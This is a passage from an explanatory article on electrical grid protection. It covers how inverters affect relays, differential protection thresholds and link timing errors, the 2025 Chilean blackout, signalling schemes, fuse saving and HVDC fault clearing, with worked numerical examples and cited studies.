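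Overcurrent relays may therefore not detect the fault. Distance relays should be affected less, because they use the ratio of voltage to current, which need not change when the current is smaller. But an inverter's software also controls the timing of its current and how it divides among the line's three conductors, or phases. Distance relays commonly use these patterns to identify which phases are involved in the fault, and therefore which voltage and current to use in the ratio. Slane and Mate report simulations in which relays misidentified the fault. When inverters supplied unbalanced current, as German rules require, the relays identified some faults correctly but still misidentified others. Control methods differ between manufacturers and often between models, so engineers cannot correct for all inverters in the same way.

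In *Influence of Converter Current Limiting and Prioritization on Protection*, Quintero, Lacerda and colleagues (2025) used simulations to measure how large the error could be. They replaced several generators in a standard test network with inverters and placed faults on one line, in an area where inverters supplied most of the fault current. One fault, between two phases and earth, was at 80 per cent of the line's length. The phase-to-earth measurement put it anywhere from 81 to 125 per cent, depending on how the inverters controlled their current. The estimate was most accurate with conventional generators alone.

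On the 100-kilometre line, an estimate of 125 kilometres would put the fault outside both zone 1 and zone 2. The measurement between the two faulty phases was much more accurate in the study, so a relay using it could still have tripped promptly. If the fault were between a single phase and earth, the relay would not have this second measurement.

The more accurate measurement at first had an error in the opposite direction, placing a fault at the far end of the line within zone 1. The error lasted only a few milliseconds, but a relay that acted on it would trip a healthy line. Inverters can therefore reduce both dependability and security. Shortening zone 1 to prevent the needless trip would make the relay slower for more of the faults on its own line.

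Quintero and colleagues also tested differential protection, which compares the currents at the two ends of the line. Engineers usually assume that inverters do not affect it. It generally identified faults inside the line correctly, whichever control method the inverters used. For faults just outside the line, its measurements sometimes entered the tripping region, in one case for three successive samples on a phase that had no fault. A relay that needed only one such sample would have disconnected a healthy line. Requiring more samples to agree would prevent that but would slow the trip slightly. The results come from simulations of a single line, so they don't show how often this weakness would matter in service.

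Inverters can also disconnect themselves because of a fault elsewhere. During a Californian wildfire in 2016, protection cleared each fault within about 70 milliseconds, but many solar inverters at healthy power stations stopped supplying current and took several seconds to resume. Slane and Mate report that the grid lost nearly 1,200 megawatts of generation at one point. A technical standard published in 2022 calls for inverters to keep operating through a wider range of disturbances, but it is not compulsory everywhere in the United States.

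A relay can avoid the problem of low fault current by using the first instant of the fault. A sudden short circuit sends a wave of changing voltage along the line at close to the speed of light. *Pre-Fault Voltage Discrimination and Time-Domain Protection for Distribution Networks with Inverter-Based Resources* (Zhao, Bouffard and Joós, 2026) proposes a relay for local networks that compares the size of this wave with the voltage just before it arrived. A fault should produce a wave about as large as that voltage and opposite in sign, while ordinary switching produces a smaller one.

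If the wave is large enough, the relay trips at once. If it is too small to be conclusive, the relay spends about half a cycle checking that the current does not come from switching on a transformer. A fault that begins when the voltage is almost zero may produce no measurable wave, so the relay uses the size of the current instead. Like a distance relay, it acts immediately on clear evidence and waits when the evidence is weaker.

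Zhao and colleagues tested the method on 14 faults in a simulated microgrid connected to a physical controller. The relay detected 11 of them in less than a millisecond and the other three within 9 milliseconds, and it did not trip for any of the switching operations they tried. A simulated inverse-time overcurrent relay took 26 to 128 milliseconds to detect the faults. A relay in service would meet far more faults and switching operations than they tested. The method also detects faults without locating them. Zhao and colleagues leave for future work versions that combine measurements from several points.

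## How does unit protection find a fault without waiting?

Even a distance relay cannot reliably distinguish a fault just before the far end of its line from one just beyond it. Unit protection solves this by also measuring at the far end. Its most common form, differential protection, compares the current entering a section with the current leaving it. If they differ by more than a set amount, the relay treats this as a fault inside the section and trips at once.

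The comparison works because electric charge does not build up in a conductor. The total current flowing into any part of a circuit therefore equals the total flowing out, which is Kirchhoff's current law. If 1,000 amperes enter a healthy section, 1,000 leave it. A short circuit gives the current another way out, so the measured currents entering and leaving no longer match.

Suppose engineers fit current transformers at both ends of every section in the four-section example. When the tree falls on section 4, the fault current passes through sections 1, 2 and 3, so the same current enters and leaves each of them. But 2,000 amperes enter section 4 and almost none leave. Only section 4's relay measures a difference, so it doesn't have to wait for any other relay.

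ABB calls differential protection "absolutely selective" and says it typically operates in less than one cycle, or 20 milliseconds at 50 hertz. The fault on section 1 lasted 1.23 seconds with time grading, including the time breaker A took to open. A differential relay would shorten it to about 0.07 seconds, and the conductor would absorb about an eighteenth as much energy.

*Useful Applications for Differential Relays With Both KCL and ATB 87 Elements* (Hostetler, Thompson and Hargrave, 2024) points out that the positions of the current transformers fix the edges of the zone, so engineers need not coordinate the relay with devices elsewhere. Loops and extra power stations, which upset time grading, don't cause problems here. The relay also doesn't need a large fault current, which helps where inverters supply the current.

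The same method protects generators, transformers and busbars. On a busbar, the relay adds up the currents in all the connected lines, counting inflows as positive and outflows as negative, and the total should be zero.

### A threshold that rises with the current

In practice the measurements never match exactly. The standard for current transformers used with relays allows an error of up to 10 per cent at currents up to 20 times their rating (Behrendt, Costello and Zocholl, 2008, *Considerations for Using High-Impedance or Low-Impedance Relays for Bus Differential Protection*). If the measurements at the two ends of a line differ by 5 per cent, a load of 1,000 amperes produces a false difference of 50 amperes. A current of 10,000 amperes passing through the line to a fault further on produces a false difference of 500 amperes.

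A fixed threshold of 200 amperes would be fine for the load but would trip a healthy line during the distant fault. Raising it to 600 amperes would prevent that, but the relay would then miss small faults on its own line. Engineers therefore let the threshold rise with the current passing through. A common form of this biased rule is to trip if

|I₁ + I₂| > basic setting + slope × (|I₁| + |I₂|) / 2

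where I₁ and I₂ are the currents at the two ends, each counted as positive when it flows into the section. On a healthy line they have opposite signs and nearly cancel. The last part of the formula is the average size of the two currents, which engineers call the restraint current.

With a basic setting of 200 amperes and a slope of 30 per cent, the relay does not trip for the distant fault. If one end measures 10,250 amperes and the other 9,750, the difference is 500 amperes and the average is 10,000. That difference is well below the threshold, which is 200 + 0.3 × 10,000, or 3,200 amperes.

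Now suppose the fault is on the line itself, with 6,000 amperes flowing in from one end and 4,000 from the other. Both currents flow inward, so they add up to 10,000 amperes instead of cancelling. At an average current of 5,000 amperes, the threshold is only 1,700, so the relay trips.

The threshold can even be lower than the load current. For a load of 400 amperes it is 320 amperes, whereas the time-graded relay A needed 600 to avoid tripping on that load. ABB reports that some differential relays respond to a fault current of only a few per cent of the rated current.

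Manufacturers define the rule differently. In the relays that Behrendt and colleagues describe, the basic setting and the slope are two separate conditions, and the restraint is the sum of the currents instead of their average. *Application Considerations for Protecting Transformers With Dual Breaker Terminals* (Uddin, Bapary and colleagues, 2018) reports that American Electric Power buys relays from two manufacturers, one using the sum as the restraint and the other using the largest single current.

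A 30 per cent slope therefore means different things in different relays. Suppose a line carries a load of 1,000 amperes and a small fault draws another 600 from one end, so that 1,600 amperes enter and 1,000 leave. A relay that uses the average, 1,300 amperes, has a threshold of 590 and just trips. If it used the sum, 2,600 amperes, the slope alone would require a difference of 780 amperes, and the relay would miss the fault. The London relay also had a valid setting that meant something different from what the engineers intended.

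### Differences without a fault

Measuring errors of a few per cent are easy to handle. The most troublesome false differences occur when the current transformers saturate. The line current magnetises a current transformer's iron core, first in one direction and then in the other. The core can be magnetised only up to a limit. Once it reaches that limit, the transformer's output drops for part of each cycle, even though the line current has not changed.

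Uddin and colleagues say the main cause is that, in the first few cycles of many faults, current flows more strongly in one direction than in the other, which drives the core towards its limit. If a breaker interrupts the fault before this imbalance dies away, the core can stay partly magnetised, which affects how it behaves when current next flows.

A fault just outside the section is the worst case, because a very large current passes through the section and one transformer may saturate before the other. Suppose 10,000 amperes pass through but the output at one end falls to the equivalent of 5,000. The average is then 7,500 amperes, which sets the threshold at 2,450. The difference of 5,000 exceeds that threshold, so the relay trips a healthy line.

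One remedy is a steeper slope at high currents. ABB describes relays in which the slope increases once the restraint current passes a set point. Behrendt and colleagues describe a method that uses the few milliseconds before the core saturates, while the measurements are still correct. If the restraint current rises then but the difference does not, the fault must be outside, and the relay switches to a steeper slope.

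With a slope of 80 per cent, the threshold in the example would be 6,200 amperes and the relay would not trip. If a second fault then developed on the line itself, fed by 6,000 and 4,000 amperes, the threshold would be 4,200 amperes and the relay would still trip. While the steeper slope was in use, the relay would miss only smaller faults.

Engineers can also choose current transformers that are less likely to saturate, but this reduces sensitivity. Uddin and colleagues explain that using only half the turns of a transformer's winding doubles the current it sends to the relay, which makes small faults easier to detect. But the winding can then produce only half the voltage, while the doubled current needs twice the voltage to flow through the same wiring. The transformer's ability to supply the relay without saturating therefore falls to a quarter.

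Power transformers, which change the voltage between parts of the network, pose a different problem. A transformer that halves the voltage roughly doubles the current, so the relay must first scale its measurements. When a breaker connects a transformer to the supply, the transformer may also briefly draw a large current to magnetise its core. This inrush enters on one side and does not leave on the other. Behrendt and colleagues say it can reach six to ten times the full-load current.

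For a transformer with a full-load current of 500 amperes, an inrush of 3,000 amperes gives a difference of 3,000, an average of 1,500 and a threshold of 650. A steeper slope would not help, because the difference is twice the average, as it would be for a real fault fed from one side.

The relay therefore has to examine the shape of the current wave. ABB notes that inrush usually contains a strong second harmonic, a component at twice the network's frequency, and relays can block the trip while this component is large. However, Hostetler and colleagues point out that such checks delay the trip for real faults, so many relays also have an element that trips on the size of the difference alone. Engineers must set it above the highest inrush they expect, so it speeds up the response only to severe faults.

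A broken or short-circuited connection to a current transformer can also look like a fault. If a line carries 1,000 amperes and the signal from one end is lost, the relay calculates a difference of 1,000 amperes, which exceeds a threshold of 350. Behrendt and colleagues suggest checking the restraint current, which rises along with the difference in a real fault but falls when a signal is lost. If it falls while the difference rises, the relay can raise an alarm or disable its differential function instead of tripping.

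A long cable can produce a real difference even when it is healthy, because it draws a small current as it stores and releases charge in every cycle. ABB advises a basic setting above the largest value this current can reach. In the example, the 200-ampere setting would suit a cable that drew 150 amperes, but a cable that drew 250 would need a higher setting.

### Comparing the same moment at both ends

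On a busbar or a transformer, the measuring points are close together and a single relay can read them all. The ends of a line may be 100 kilometres apart, so each end usually has its own relay, and the two exchange measurements over a communication link. Some other schemes exchange only yes-or-no signals, but differential relays need current measurements taken at the same moment.

At 50 hertz the current completes a cycle of 360 degrees in 20 milliseconds, so it moves through 18 degrees every millisecond. If a relay compares its own current with one measured a millisecond earlier at the far end, the two will not cancel even on a healthy line. For a current I and an error of θ degrees, the false difference is

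2 × I × sin(θ/2)

Many relays correct for the time a measurement spends on the link by sending a message to the far end and timing the reply. They subtract the time the far relay took to answer and treat half of the remainder as the delay in each direction. If the message takes 5 milliseconds to arrive and the reply takes 7 to return, the relay calculates 6 for each direction, an error of 1 millisecond, which is half the difference between the two delays.

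The table shows the effect on a healthy line with a load of 1,000 amperes. With the earlier settings, the threshold is 500 amperes.

| Difference between the two delays | Timing error | Angle | False difference | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 0° | 0 A | No trip |
| 2 ms | 1 ms | 18° | 313 A | No trip |
| 4 ms | 2 ms | 36° | 618 A | Needless trip |

The false difference grows in proportion to the current. If the delays differ by 4 milliseconds, the relay would trip the healthy line at any load above about 630 amperes. If they differ by 2 milliseconds, it would tolerate any ordinary load. But if a fault beyond the line drew 10,000 amperes through it, the timing error alone would produce a false difference of about 3,130 amperes, just below the threshold of 3,200. Slight saturation at one end could then cause a trip.

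A shared clock, usually based on satellite signals, removes the need to assume equal delays, but the relays then depend on the clock. If the link fails completely, the relay must suspend the comparison, because it would otherwise treat the missing measurement as zero current. Restoring the link is also risky, because the relays must realign their measurements before they can safely trip.

### Chile, 25 February 2025

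A needless trip during such a repair started a blackout across almost all of Chile. The transmission company Interchile owned a 500-kilovolt line that was carrying about 1,800 megawatts from north to south, on two parallel circuits between the Nueva Maitencillo and Nueva Pan de Azúcar substations. Each circuit had two protection systems with a differential function. According to the grid coordinator's failure study, *Estudio para análisis de falla EAF 089/2025* (2025), a communication module had failed and left the differential function of system 1 inactive on both circuits. System 2 was still protecting them over a backup link.

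At 15:15:41 Interchile's staff were trying to restore the failed link. As the relays of system 1 resynchronised, their differential function tripped both circuits. The coordinator found no fault on the line or anywhere else on the high-voltage grid. Interchile called the trip unexpected and had not established its cause by March 2025, so a timing error of the kind described above may or may not have been responsible.

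AméricaEconomía's *ISA InterChile caused a mega-outage with an uninformed maneuver* (2025) describes the coordinator's letter to the electricity regulator. Interchile had reported the failed module at 13:35 and said the backup link was fully operational, so the coordinator let the grid run normally. The coordinator told the regulator that Interchile then worked on the protection without a permit and without informing the control centre. In its failure study, the coordinator adds that it could have taken precautions if Interchile had declared a risk to both circuits.

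Duplicating the protection did not help, because system 1 could evidently trip the line on its own. Requiring both systems to agree would probably have prevented the trip, but it would also have left the line without differential protection for the hour and forty minutes when system 1 was inactive. Disconnecting system 1's trip output during the repair would have been a better precaution, since system 2 was working. The second circuit did not help either, because the coordinator was running the grid to withstand the loss of one circuit and the same repair affected both.

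The 1,800 megawatts moved to a weaker parallel 220-kilovolt route, where the power swung so violently that other relays opened that route too. Breakers at one end of the first circuit reclosed automatically after 1.3 seconds, but the other end was still open. The grid separated 1.6 seconds after the trip, according to *Chilean Grid Blackout of February 2025* (Velar, 2025), a presentation by one of the coordinator's managers. The centre-south, with about 70 per cent of the system, collapsed in about 4 seconds, and the north in about 4 minutes. pv magazine (2025) reported that the blackout affected 14 of Chile's 16 regions and more than 90 per cent of the population.

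The separation did not have to end in a blackout. The centre-south had lost the power it was importing, so its generators slowed and the frequency fell. Automatic load shedding should have disconnected enough customers to restore the balance. Velar reports that 1,450 megawatts of generation disconnected earlier than expected, which made the shortage worse. Load shedding also cut off small solar plants and other local generators on the same circuits as the customers. According to the coordinator's failure study, load shedding in several companies' areas removed more generation than demand, a net loss of 83.5 megawatts.

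Velar found that the centre-south stayed stable in a simulation in which generators and load shedding worked correctly. A later paper by the coordinator's staff, *Dynamic Behaviour and Instability During the 2025 Chilean Blackout* (Velar, Espinoza and colleagues, 2026), similarly found that the grid could probably have avoided total collapse if generators and emergency controls had met existing requirements.

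The coordinator had a stake in this result. Peña reported in the newspaper *Diario Financiero* in August 2025 that the regulator had brought charges against the coordinator's board and eight electricity companies. But a university team reached much the same conclusion in a study that the coordinator commissioned. The team found that both parts of the grid would have survived if all generators had stayed connected and the emergency controls had worked as instructed. It also criticised how poorly the coordinator and the regulator had worked together, and said there was no justification for a delay of more than five years in installing equipment to split the grid automatically in an emergency.

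These simulations explain why the disturbance spread, but the original trip was still a mistake. Even if every generator and control had worked correctly, the fast relay's needless trip would have cut the grid's main north-south route, and load shedding would have cut off some customers. The outage would probably have been much smaller, though.

### Faults outside the boundary

A differential relay does not respond to faults outside its section, however serious, so it can trip without waiting, but it provides no backup for its neighbours. Suppose each section in the example has only a differential relay, and breaker D sticks during the fault on section 4. The relay on section 3 measures the same current entering and leaving, so it never trips. With time grading, relay C would have tripped after 0.46 seconds.

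ABB recommends using time-graded protection in parallel with fast schemes whose zones do not extend into the next section, and the same reasoning applies to differential relays. The time-graded relays can be slow because they only have to act when the faster protection fails.

A faster form of backup deals with breakers that stick. Behrendt and colleagues describe a timer that starts when the relay orders a trip. If current is still flowing when the timer runs out, the relay trips every other breaker that could feed the fault. Suppose the relay on section 4 orders a trip after 0.02 seconds, breaker D should take 0.05 seconds to open, and engineers add a margin of 0.05 seconds. The relay would signal breaker C after 0.12 seconds, about a quarter of the time-graded delay.

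The margin has to allow for the current transformer as well as the breaker. Behrendt and colleagues note that a current transformer can keep producing a fading signal for several cycles after the breaker has interrupted the line current. If the relay treats this signal as a continuing fault, it will trip healthy parts of the network. Some relays can detect the fading signal, which makes a shorter margin safe.

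A busbar relay can also deal with a fault in the gap between a breaker and its current transformer. If the breaker is open but its current transformer still carries current, the relay signals the far end of the line to trip.

None of this helps if the relay itself fails, because a failed relay won't send a trip signal or start the timer. Distant relays may then clear the fault if it draws enough current. Uddin and colleagues expect them to detect most busbar faults, which usually draw very large currents. A short circuit between a few turns of a transformer's winding is much harder to detect from a distance, because the current at the transformer's terminals hardly changes even when the current in those turns is high enough to burn the steel core. Uddin and colleagues consider distant backup unreliable for such faults and recommend a second relay on the transformer itself.

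In theory, a second relay can greatly reduce downtime. Hostetler and colleagues estimate that a scheme with a single relay combining two differential functions would be completely out of action for 382 millionths of the time, or about 3.3 hours a year. A duplicate relay lowers the estimate to 0.146 millionths, or less than five seconds a year. The second figure is the square of the first, so it again assumes that the relays fail independently. A shared communication link or a single repair that affects both relays would make the real figure higher.

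## What do engineers do when they can neither wait nor locate a fault exactly?

Differential protection avoids waiting, but on a long line it needs a link that carries a steady stream of accurately timed measurements, and many circuits have no such link. On those circuits, engineers can let neighbouring relays exchange a single yes-or-no signal, which is often enough to show which side of a breaker the fault is on. Or they can immediately disconnect more than the faulty part, find the fault while the power is off, and then restore the rest.

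### A signal from the next relay

In the four-section example, relay A cannot distinguish a fault at the end of section 1 from one at the start of section 2. Relay B can, because fault current flows through it only in the second case. With interlocking, when relay B detects a fault, it sends relay A a signal that blocks it from tripping. If relay A detects a fault and no signal arrives, the fault must be on section 1.

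Relay A still has to wait long enough for a signal to reach it. ABB builds up this delay from three parts.

| Part of the delay | Time | What it allows for |
|---|---|---|
| Start of relay B | Under 40 ms | Relay B has to detect the fault and switch on its signal |
| Retardation of relay A | Under 30 ms | Relay A needs time to read the signal and cannot cancel its trip at the last moment |
| Safety margin | 20 to 40 ms | Distortion in the current transformers can delay relay B |
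| Total | About 100 ms | |

The delay is shorter than a grading margin mainly because relay A waits only for relay B to detect the fault, not for breaker B to open. The delays also don't add up along the line, since each relay only has to allow time for a signal from its immediate neighbour. Relays A, B and C could all wait 100 milliseconds, and so could every relay in a row of ten.

For a fault on section 1, relay A would trip after 0.1 seconds instead of 1.18. The breaker would take another 0.05 seconds to open, so the fault would last 0.15 seconds and the conductor would absorb about an eighth as much energy as with time grading. For the fallen tree on section 4, signals from relays B, C and D would hold back relays A, B and C, so only breaker D would open.

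ABB considers interlocking especially suitable for busbars. The relay on the incoming line cannot distinguish a busbar fault from a fault just beyond the busbar on an outgoing line. But each outgoing line already has its own relay, and if none of them sends a signal, the fault must be on the busbar.

This reasoning fails if a relay sends a signal when it should not. Suppose a factory beyond breaker B has a generator that can feed 800 amperes back into a fault on section 1. If relay B responds to that current, it blocks relay A, and the fault continues. Engineers can raise relay B's signalling threshold above 800 amperes or make the relay directional. The higher threshold is practical only if faults on section 2 draw much more than 800 amperes, which is one reason the method works best where fault currents are far above load currents.

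A stuck breaker causes a similar problem. If breaker D fails to open for the fault on section 4, relay D still detects the fault and keeps blocking relay C's fast trip. ABB therefore requires time-graded protection in parallel. The blocking signal doesn't affect relay C's ordinary timer, which trips at 0.46 seconds, as before.

The signal wire between relays B and A can also break. Relay A then receives no signal for the fault on section 4 and trips after 100 milliseconds. All four towns lose power because of a fault that should have affected only one town.

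### The two ends of a line

A distance relay has the same difficulty near the far end of its line, where its estimate of the distance to a fault is too rough to show whether the fault is on that line or the next. Suppose the relay on the 100-kilometre line is at the western end and a second relay is at the eastern end. A fault 95 kilometres from the western relay is on the line, in front of the eastern relay, while one at 103 kilometres is on the next line, behind it. The eastern relay can determine the fault's direction from the timing of the current relative to the voltage, so one signal from it is enough for the western relay to determine which line the fault is on.

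Engineers can use the signal either to block a trip or to permit one. In a blocking scheme, the eastern relay sends a signal if the fault is behind it. The western relay trips for any fault within its zone 2, which reaches 120 kilometres, unless that signal arrives within a short wait. In a permissive scheme, the eastern relay sends a signal if the fault is in front of it, and the western relay trips for a zone 2 fault as soon as it receives the signal. The western relay signals the eastern one in the same way.

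If the signal takes 0.02 seconds to arrive and the blocking scheme waits 0.05 seconds, both schemes are faster than zone 2's normal delay of 0.15 seconds. The permissive scheme is faster than the blocking scheme because the western relay can act as soon as the signal arrives, whereas a relay in the blocking scheme has to wait the full 0.05 seconds to be sure that no blocking signal is coming. Faults in the first 80 kilometres are in zone 1 and need no signal.

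### When the link fails

While the link works, the two schemes trip for the same faults. They differ when it fails.

| Fault | Scheme | Link working | Link failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| On the line, at 95 km | Blocking | Trips after 0.05 s | Trips after 0.05 s |
| On the line, at 95 km | Permissive | Trips after 0.02 s | Trips after 0.15 s |
| On the next line, at 103 km | Blocking | No trip | Needless trip after 0.05 s |
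| On the next line, at 103 km | Permissive | No trip | No trip |

If the link fails, the blocking scheme can take a healthy line out of service for any fault in the first 20 kilometres of the next line. The permissive scheme trips late, but only for faults in the last 20 kilometres of its own line, where it waits out the ordinary zone 2 delay.

Whether an extra 0.13 seconds is worse than losing a healthy line depends on the network. The needless trip may do no harm on a lightly loaded network with several parallel lines. If the network is close to losing stability, though, the longer fault could make a generator fall out of step. This is the familiar choice between dependability and security, but here engineers are choosing which error a broken link will cause.

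They also have to consider when the link is likely to break. Some links save the cost of a separate cable by sending their signal along the conductors of the protected line, but a fault on that line can then weaken or cut off the signal. This is a serious problem for a permissive scheme, which needs the signal when the line has a fault, but not for a blocking scheme, which needs it only when the fault is somewhere else and the line is intact. Blocking schemes are therefore better suited to signals sent along the line itself, and permissive schemes to a separate fibre-optic or radio link.

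A blocking link is normally silent, so a break in it may go unnoticed until the next fault outside the line causes a needless trip. Engineers can test the link at regular intervals, or they can send a continuous guard signal whose disappearance raises an alarm. In an unblocking scheme, the relay also treats the loss of the guard signal as permission to trip for a short time, often around 0.15 seconds, because a fault on the line may have caused the loss. After that, the relay withdraws the permission and treats the link as broken.

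The permissive scheme also depends on both relays detecting the fault. If the eastern end has only solar panels or batteries behind it, the fault current from that side may be too small for the eastern relay to detect, so that relay sends no permission. In a blocking scheme, the same relay would send no signal and the western relay would trip correctly. One remedy for the permissive scheme is to have the relay at the weak end return any permission it receives, unless it has detected a fault behind it.

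### Disconnecting more than the fault

All these schemes need a relay in the right place to send the signal. Many local networks don't have one, so engineers use a wide trip instead, deliberately disconnecting more than the faulty part because the fault has not been located.

Fuse saving is a common example. An overhead line leaves a substation and feeds several branches, each protected by a fuse. The relay at the substation can detect a fault on a branch but cannot identify which branch it is on. If the relay waits, the fuse on the faulty branch blows, and only that branch loses power. But its customers stay without it until someone replaces the fuse, even if the fault lasted only a moment.

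GE Vernova reports that 70 to 95 per cent of faults on overhead lines do not persist if the circuit is disconnected quickly. Lightning causes most of them, and the arc goes out when the current stops. The range comes from a textbook chapter whose references end in 1955, so it may not match a modern network, but most faults are still temporary for the same reason.

The scheme first trips the main breaker with an instantaneous relay, before any fuse can blow, and all the branches lose power. It then switches off that relay and immediately recloses the breaker. If the fault has gone, every customer has power again. If the fault is still there, only a slower inverse-time relay can trip the breaker, so the fuse on the faulty branch has time to blow. Once the breaker has stayed closed for a set time, the scheme switches the instantaneous relay back on.

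Suppose the line serves 1,000 customers on ten equal branches and 80 per cent of faults are temporary. Replacing a fuse takes two hours, and the breaker stays open for half a second. The table shows the effect of 100 faults spread evenly over the branches.

| | Waiting for the fuse | Fuse saving |
|---|---|---|
| Fuses blown | 100 | 20 |
| Two-hour outages for each customer | 10 | 2 |
| Half-second outages caused by faults on other branches, for each customer | 0 | 90 |
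| Total time without power | 20,000 customer-hours | About 4,014 customer-hours |

The half-second outages add only about 14 customer-hours, so fuse saving reduces the total by four-fifths. But a factory whose machines stop at every interruption might prefer ten long outages to 90 short ones. GE Vernova adds that if a factory has its own generators, they may fall out of step with the network during the interruption. The factory then has to disconnect before the utility's breaker recloses, and may have to switch off less important equipment until the supply returns.

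Fuse saving also requires the breaker to open before the fuse melts. Close to the substation, a fault may draw so much current that the fuse melts first, and customers then get both the short outage and the long one.

If a fault persists, GE Vernova's chapter recommends two or three more attempts to reclose the breaker before leaving the line out of service. Engineers can use these attempts to narrow down the fault's location. A sectionaliser is a switch that counts how often fault current has flowed through it and then stopped. After a set number, perhaps two, it opens while the line is dead. When the breaker next closes, the part beyond the sectionaliser stays disconnected and the rest of the line has power. The sectionaliser never has to interrupt fault current, so it can be much simpler and cheaper than a breaker.

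### Grids that carry direct current

An overhead line can usually withstand a fault for the twentieth of a second that a breaker needs to open. In high-voltage direct-current networks, which carry power over long distances and from offshore wind farms, faults must be cleared much faster. Converters at the terminals of these networks change alternating current into direct current and back.

Most existing direct-current systems have only two terminals. In *Converter Design for Multi-Terminal HVDC Systems with Partially-Selective DC-Circuit-Breaker-Based Protection*, Kuhn, Osterkamp and colleagues explain that these systems usually respond to a fault by stopping the converters and opening breakers on the alternating-current side, which shuts down the whole link or at least one of its two poles. With only one line, disconnecting just the faulty part would keep little of the system running. But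 European companies are planning hubs that join several converters, and shutting down a whole hub could endanger the networks connected to it.

Disconnecting only the faulty line is difficult for two reasons. An ordinary breaker relies on alternating current passing through zero many times a second, which helps to extinguish the arc between its contacts. Direct current has no such moments. The current also rises very quickly, and engineers add inductors, large coils, to slow it. If the full voltage V drives the current through an inductor of L henries, then

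rate of rise = V / L

The system that Kuhn and colleagues simulate operates at 525,000 volts and carries 1,000 megawatts per pole, or about 1,900 amperes. During a fault, the current would rise by 5,250 amperes every millisecond with a 0.1-henry inductor, or by 2,100 with a 0.25-henry one. These rough figures ignore the rest of the circuit, but they show why a relay that waits 100 milliseconds for a signal would be too slow here. The inductor doesn't help locate the fault, but it slows the rise in current, which gives the relay and breaker more time to act.

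IEEE Power & Energy Magazine (2019) distinguishes three ways of clearing a fault on a direct-current grid. Fully selective clearing uses direct-current breakers to disconnect only the faulty line. Partly selective clearing uses fewer of these breakers to split the grid into zones, and shuts down the whole zone containing the fault. Non-selective clearing shuts down the entire grid, using either breakers on the alternating-current side or converters that can stop the fault current.

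| Method | What loses power | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Fully selective | The faulty line | About 0.5 ms to locate the fault and 0.1 to 8 ms for the breaker to open |
| Partly selective | The zone with the fault | The same for separating the zones; longer for restoring the faulty one |
| Non-selective | The whole grid, temporarily | Possibly several hundred milliseconds to recover |

The times for selective clearing are the ones Kuhn and colleagues use in their simulations.

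Non-selective clearing takes so much longer because it has several steps. All the converters stop, and the alternating-current breakers open, for which engineers typically allow 100 milliseconds. The fast switches that isolate the faulty line cannot interrupt a large current, so the remaining current has to die away before they can open. Once the line is isolated, the breakers can close and the converters can restart. If the converters restart sooner, the fault returns. A longer delay reduces that risk but prolongs the outage for everyone. Parts of the grid that are clear of the fault can sometimes restart earlier.

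The main argument for a wider trip is cost. Psaras et al. (2020), in *DC fault management strategy for continuous operation of HVDC*, point out that hybrid breakers, which combine mechanical contacts with electronic switches, are expensive and take up a lot of space. In a hub with four converters, fully selective clearing needs a breaker for each of the four lines, whereas one breaker can split the hub into two zones. (Each pole needs its own set.)

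How much power a fault cuts off depends on how engineers draw the zones. Suppose two of the converters each send 2,000 megawatts to the other two. If each zone contains one sender and one receiver, losing one zone leaves 2,000 megawatts flowing in the other. If both senders are in the same zone, a fault there cuts off all 4,000 megawatts, even though half the hub is healthy.

Splitting the hub also requires the healthy zone's converters to keep running, even though they too feed the fault until the breaker between the zones opens. Kuhn and colleagues simulated one breaker with opening times from 0.1 to 8 milliseconds and inductors from 0.01 to 0.4 henries.

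| Breaker opening time | Inductor needed to keep the current within limits |
|---|---|
| 1.5 ms | At least 0.1 henries |
| 3 ms | At least 0.25 henries |
| 8 ms | None of those tested was large enough |

A larger inductor solves only part of the problem. During a fault on the alternating-current side, its stored energy flows into the converter, and above 0.2 henries this pushed the module voltage past its limit. In every design tested, the modules also lost too much of their stored energy during a direct-current fault. With a 3-millisecond breaker and 0.2 henries, excessive current shut down the healthy converter after about 7 milliseconds. With 0.25 henries the converter kept running, but the voltage available from its modules fell too low to control the power properly.

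Kuhn and colleagues calculated that the converters would need between 4.8 and 19.3 per cent more modules, with the fewest needed for the fastest breakers. Money saved on slower breakers may therefore have to go on larger converters. The results depend on how the simulated converters were controlled, and Kuhn and colleagues did not compare costs. They describe partly selective clearing as a promising option for the first European hubs, but the breakers were still at the demonstration stage.

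Engineers can also let healthy converters stop briefly and restart. This reduces the demands on the breaker, but Kuhn and colleagues warn that the connected networks may become unstable, especially if the interruption is long. The EU-funded PROMOTioN project compared protection methods on a set of test grids. According to the European Commission, it examined how robustly each method detected a fault and how clearing the fault affected the wider system.

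Recent work has focused more on recovery. *Control and recovery of DC faults in overhead line UHVDC systems* (Liu, Hong and Xu, 2026) covers lines of 800,000 volts and above, which usually run overhead and so have more temporary faults than cables do. Its procedure clears the fault, removes the remaining energy from the line, checks whether the fault is permanent, and only then restores voltage and power. In the paper's simulations, full-bridge converters recovered faster than half-bridge converters. A full-bridge converter can stop the fault current by itself, but a half-bridge converter keeps feeding the fault through its diodes after it stops switching, until a breaker opens.

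*Performance study and specification framework for DC circuit breakers* (2026) gives some support to the selective route. In simulations with four different patterns of power flow, the breakers stayed within acceptable limits and the grid always settled into a new steady state, but some of the remaining converters were overloaded. Even when the breakers isolate the fault correctly, the healthy part of the grid has to handle the power that used to flow elsewhere.

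### Reconnecting without checking

Reclosing can cause new damage if conditions have changed while the breaker was open, or if the fault is permanent and draws its full current again. Faults in underground cables are usually permanent because the arc destroys the solid insulation, which cannot recover as air does. Repeated reclosing therefore mostly adds to the damage. If an overhead conductor has fallen to the ground, reclosing makes it live again and endangers anyone nearby.

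A less obvious danger arises when the open breaker separates two groups of generators. Each group may speed up or slow down, so their voltages no longer rise and fall together. If both sides have a normal voltage V and are θ degrees apart, the voltage across the open breaker is

2 × V × sin(θ/2)

On 14 August 2003 the Argenta–Battle Creek line in Michigan reportedly reclosed with an angle difference of about 70 degrees. On a 345-kilovolt line, V, the normal voltage between a conductor and earth, is about 199,000 volts, so the formula gives roughly 228,000 volts across the breaker. At 10 degrees it would have been about 35,000. When a breaker closes across such a difference, a large current flows at once and pulls the two groups of generators towards each other. The jolt can damage their shafts or trip other lines.

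A relay at the breaker can compare the two voltages before the breaker recloses. GE Vernova recommends this synchronism check at one end of a line that might become the only connection between generating stations. A check that allowed a phase difference of at most 30 degrees, for example, would have kept the Michigan line open. A major transmission line needs this kind of information to return to service safely, but a line with only one source has nothing to fall out of step with, so its breaker can reclose without a check. Fuse saving can therefore be fast and simple on most local lines.

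### When a wide trip is tolerable

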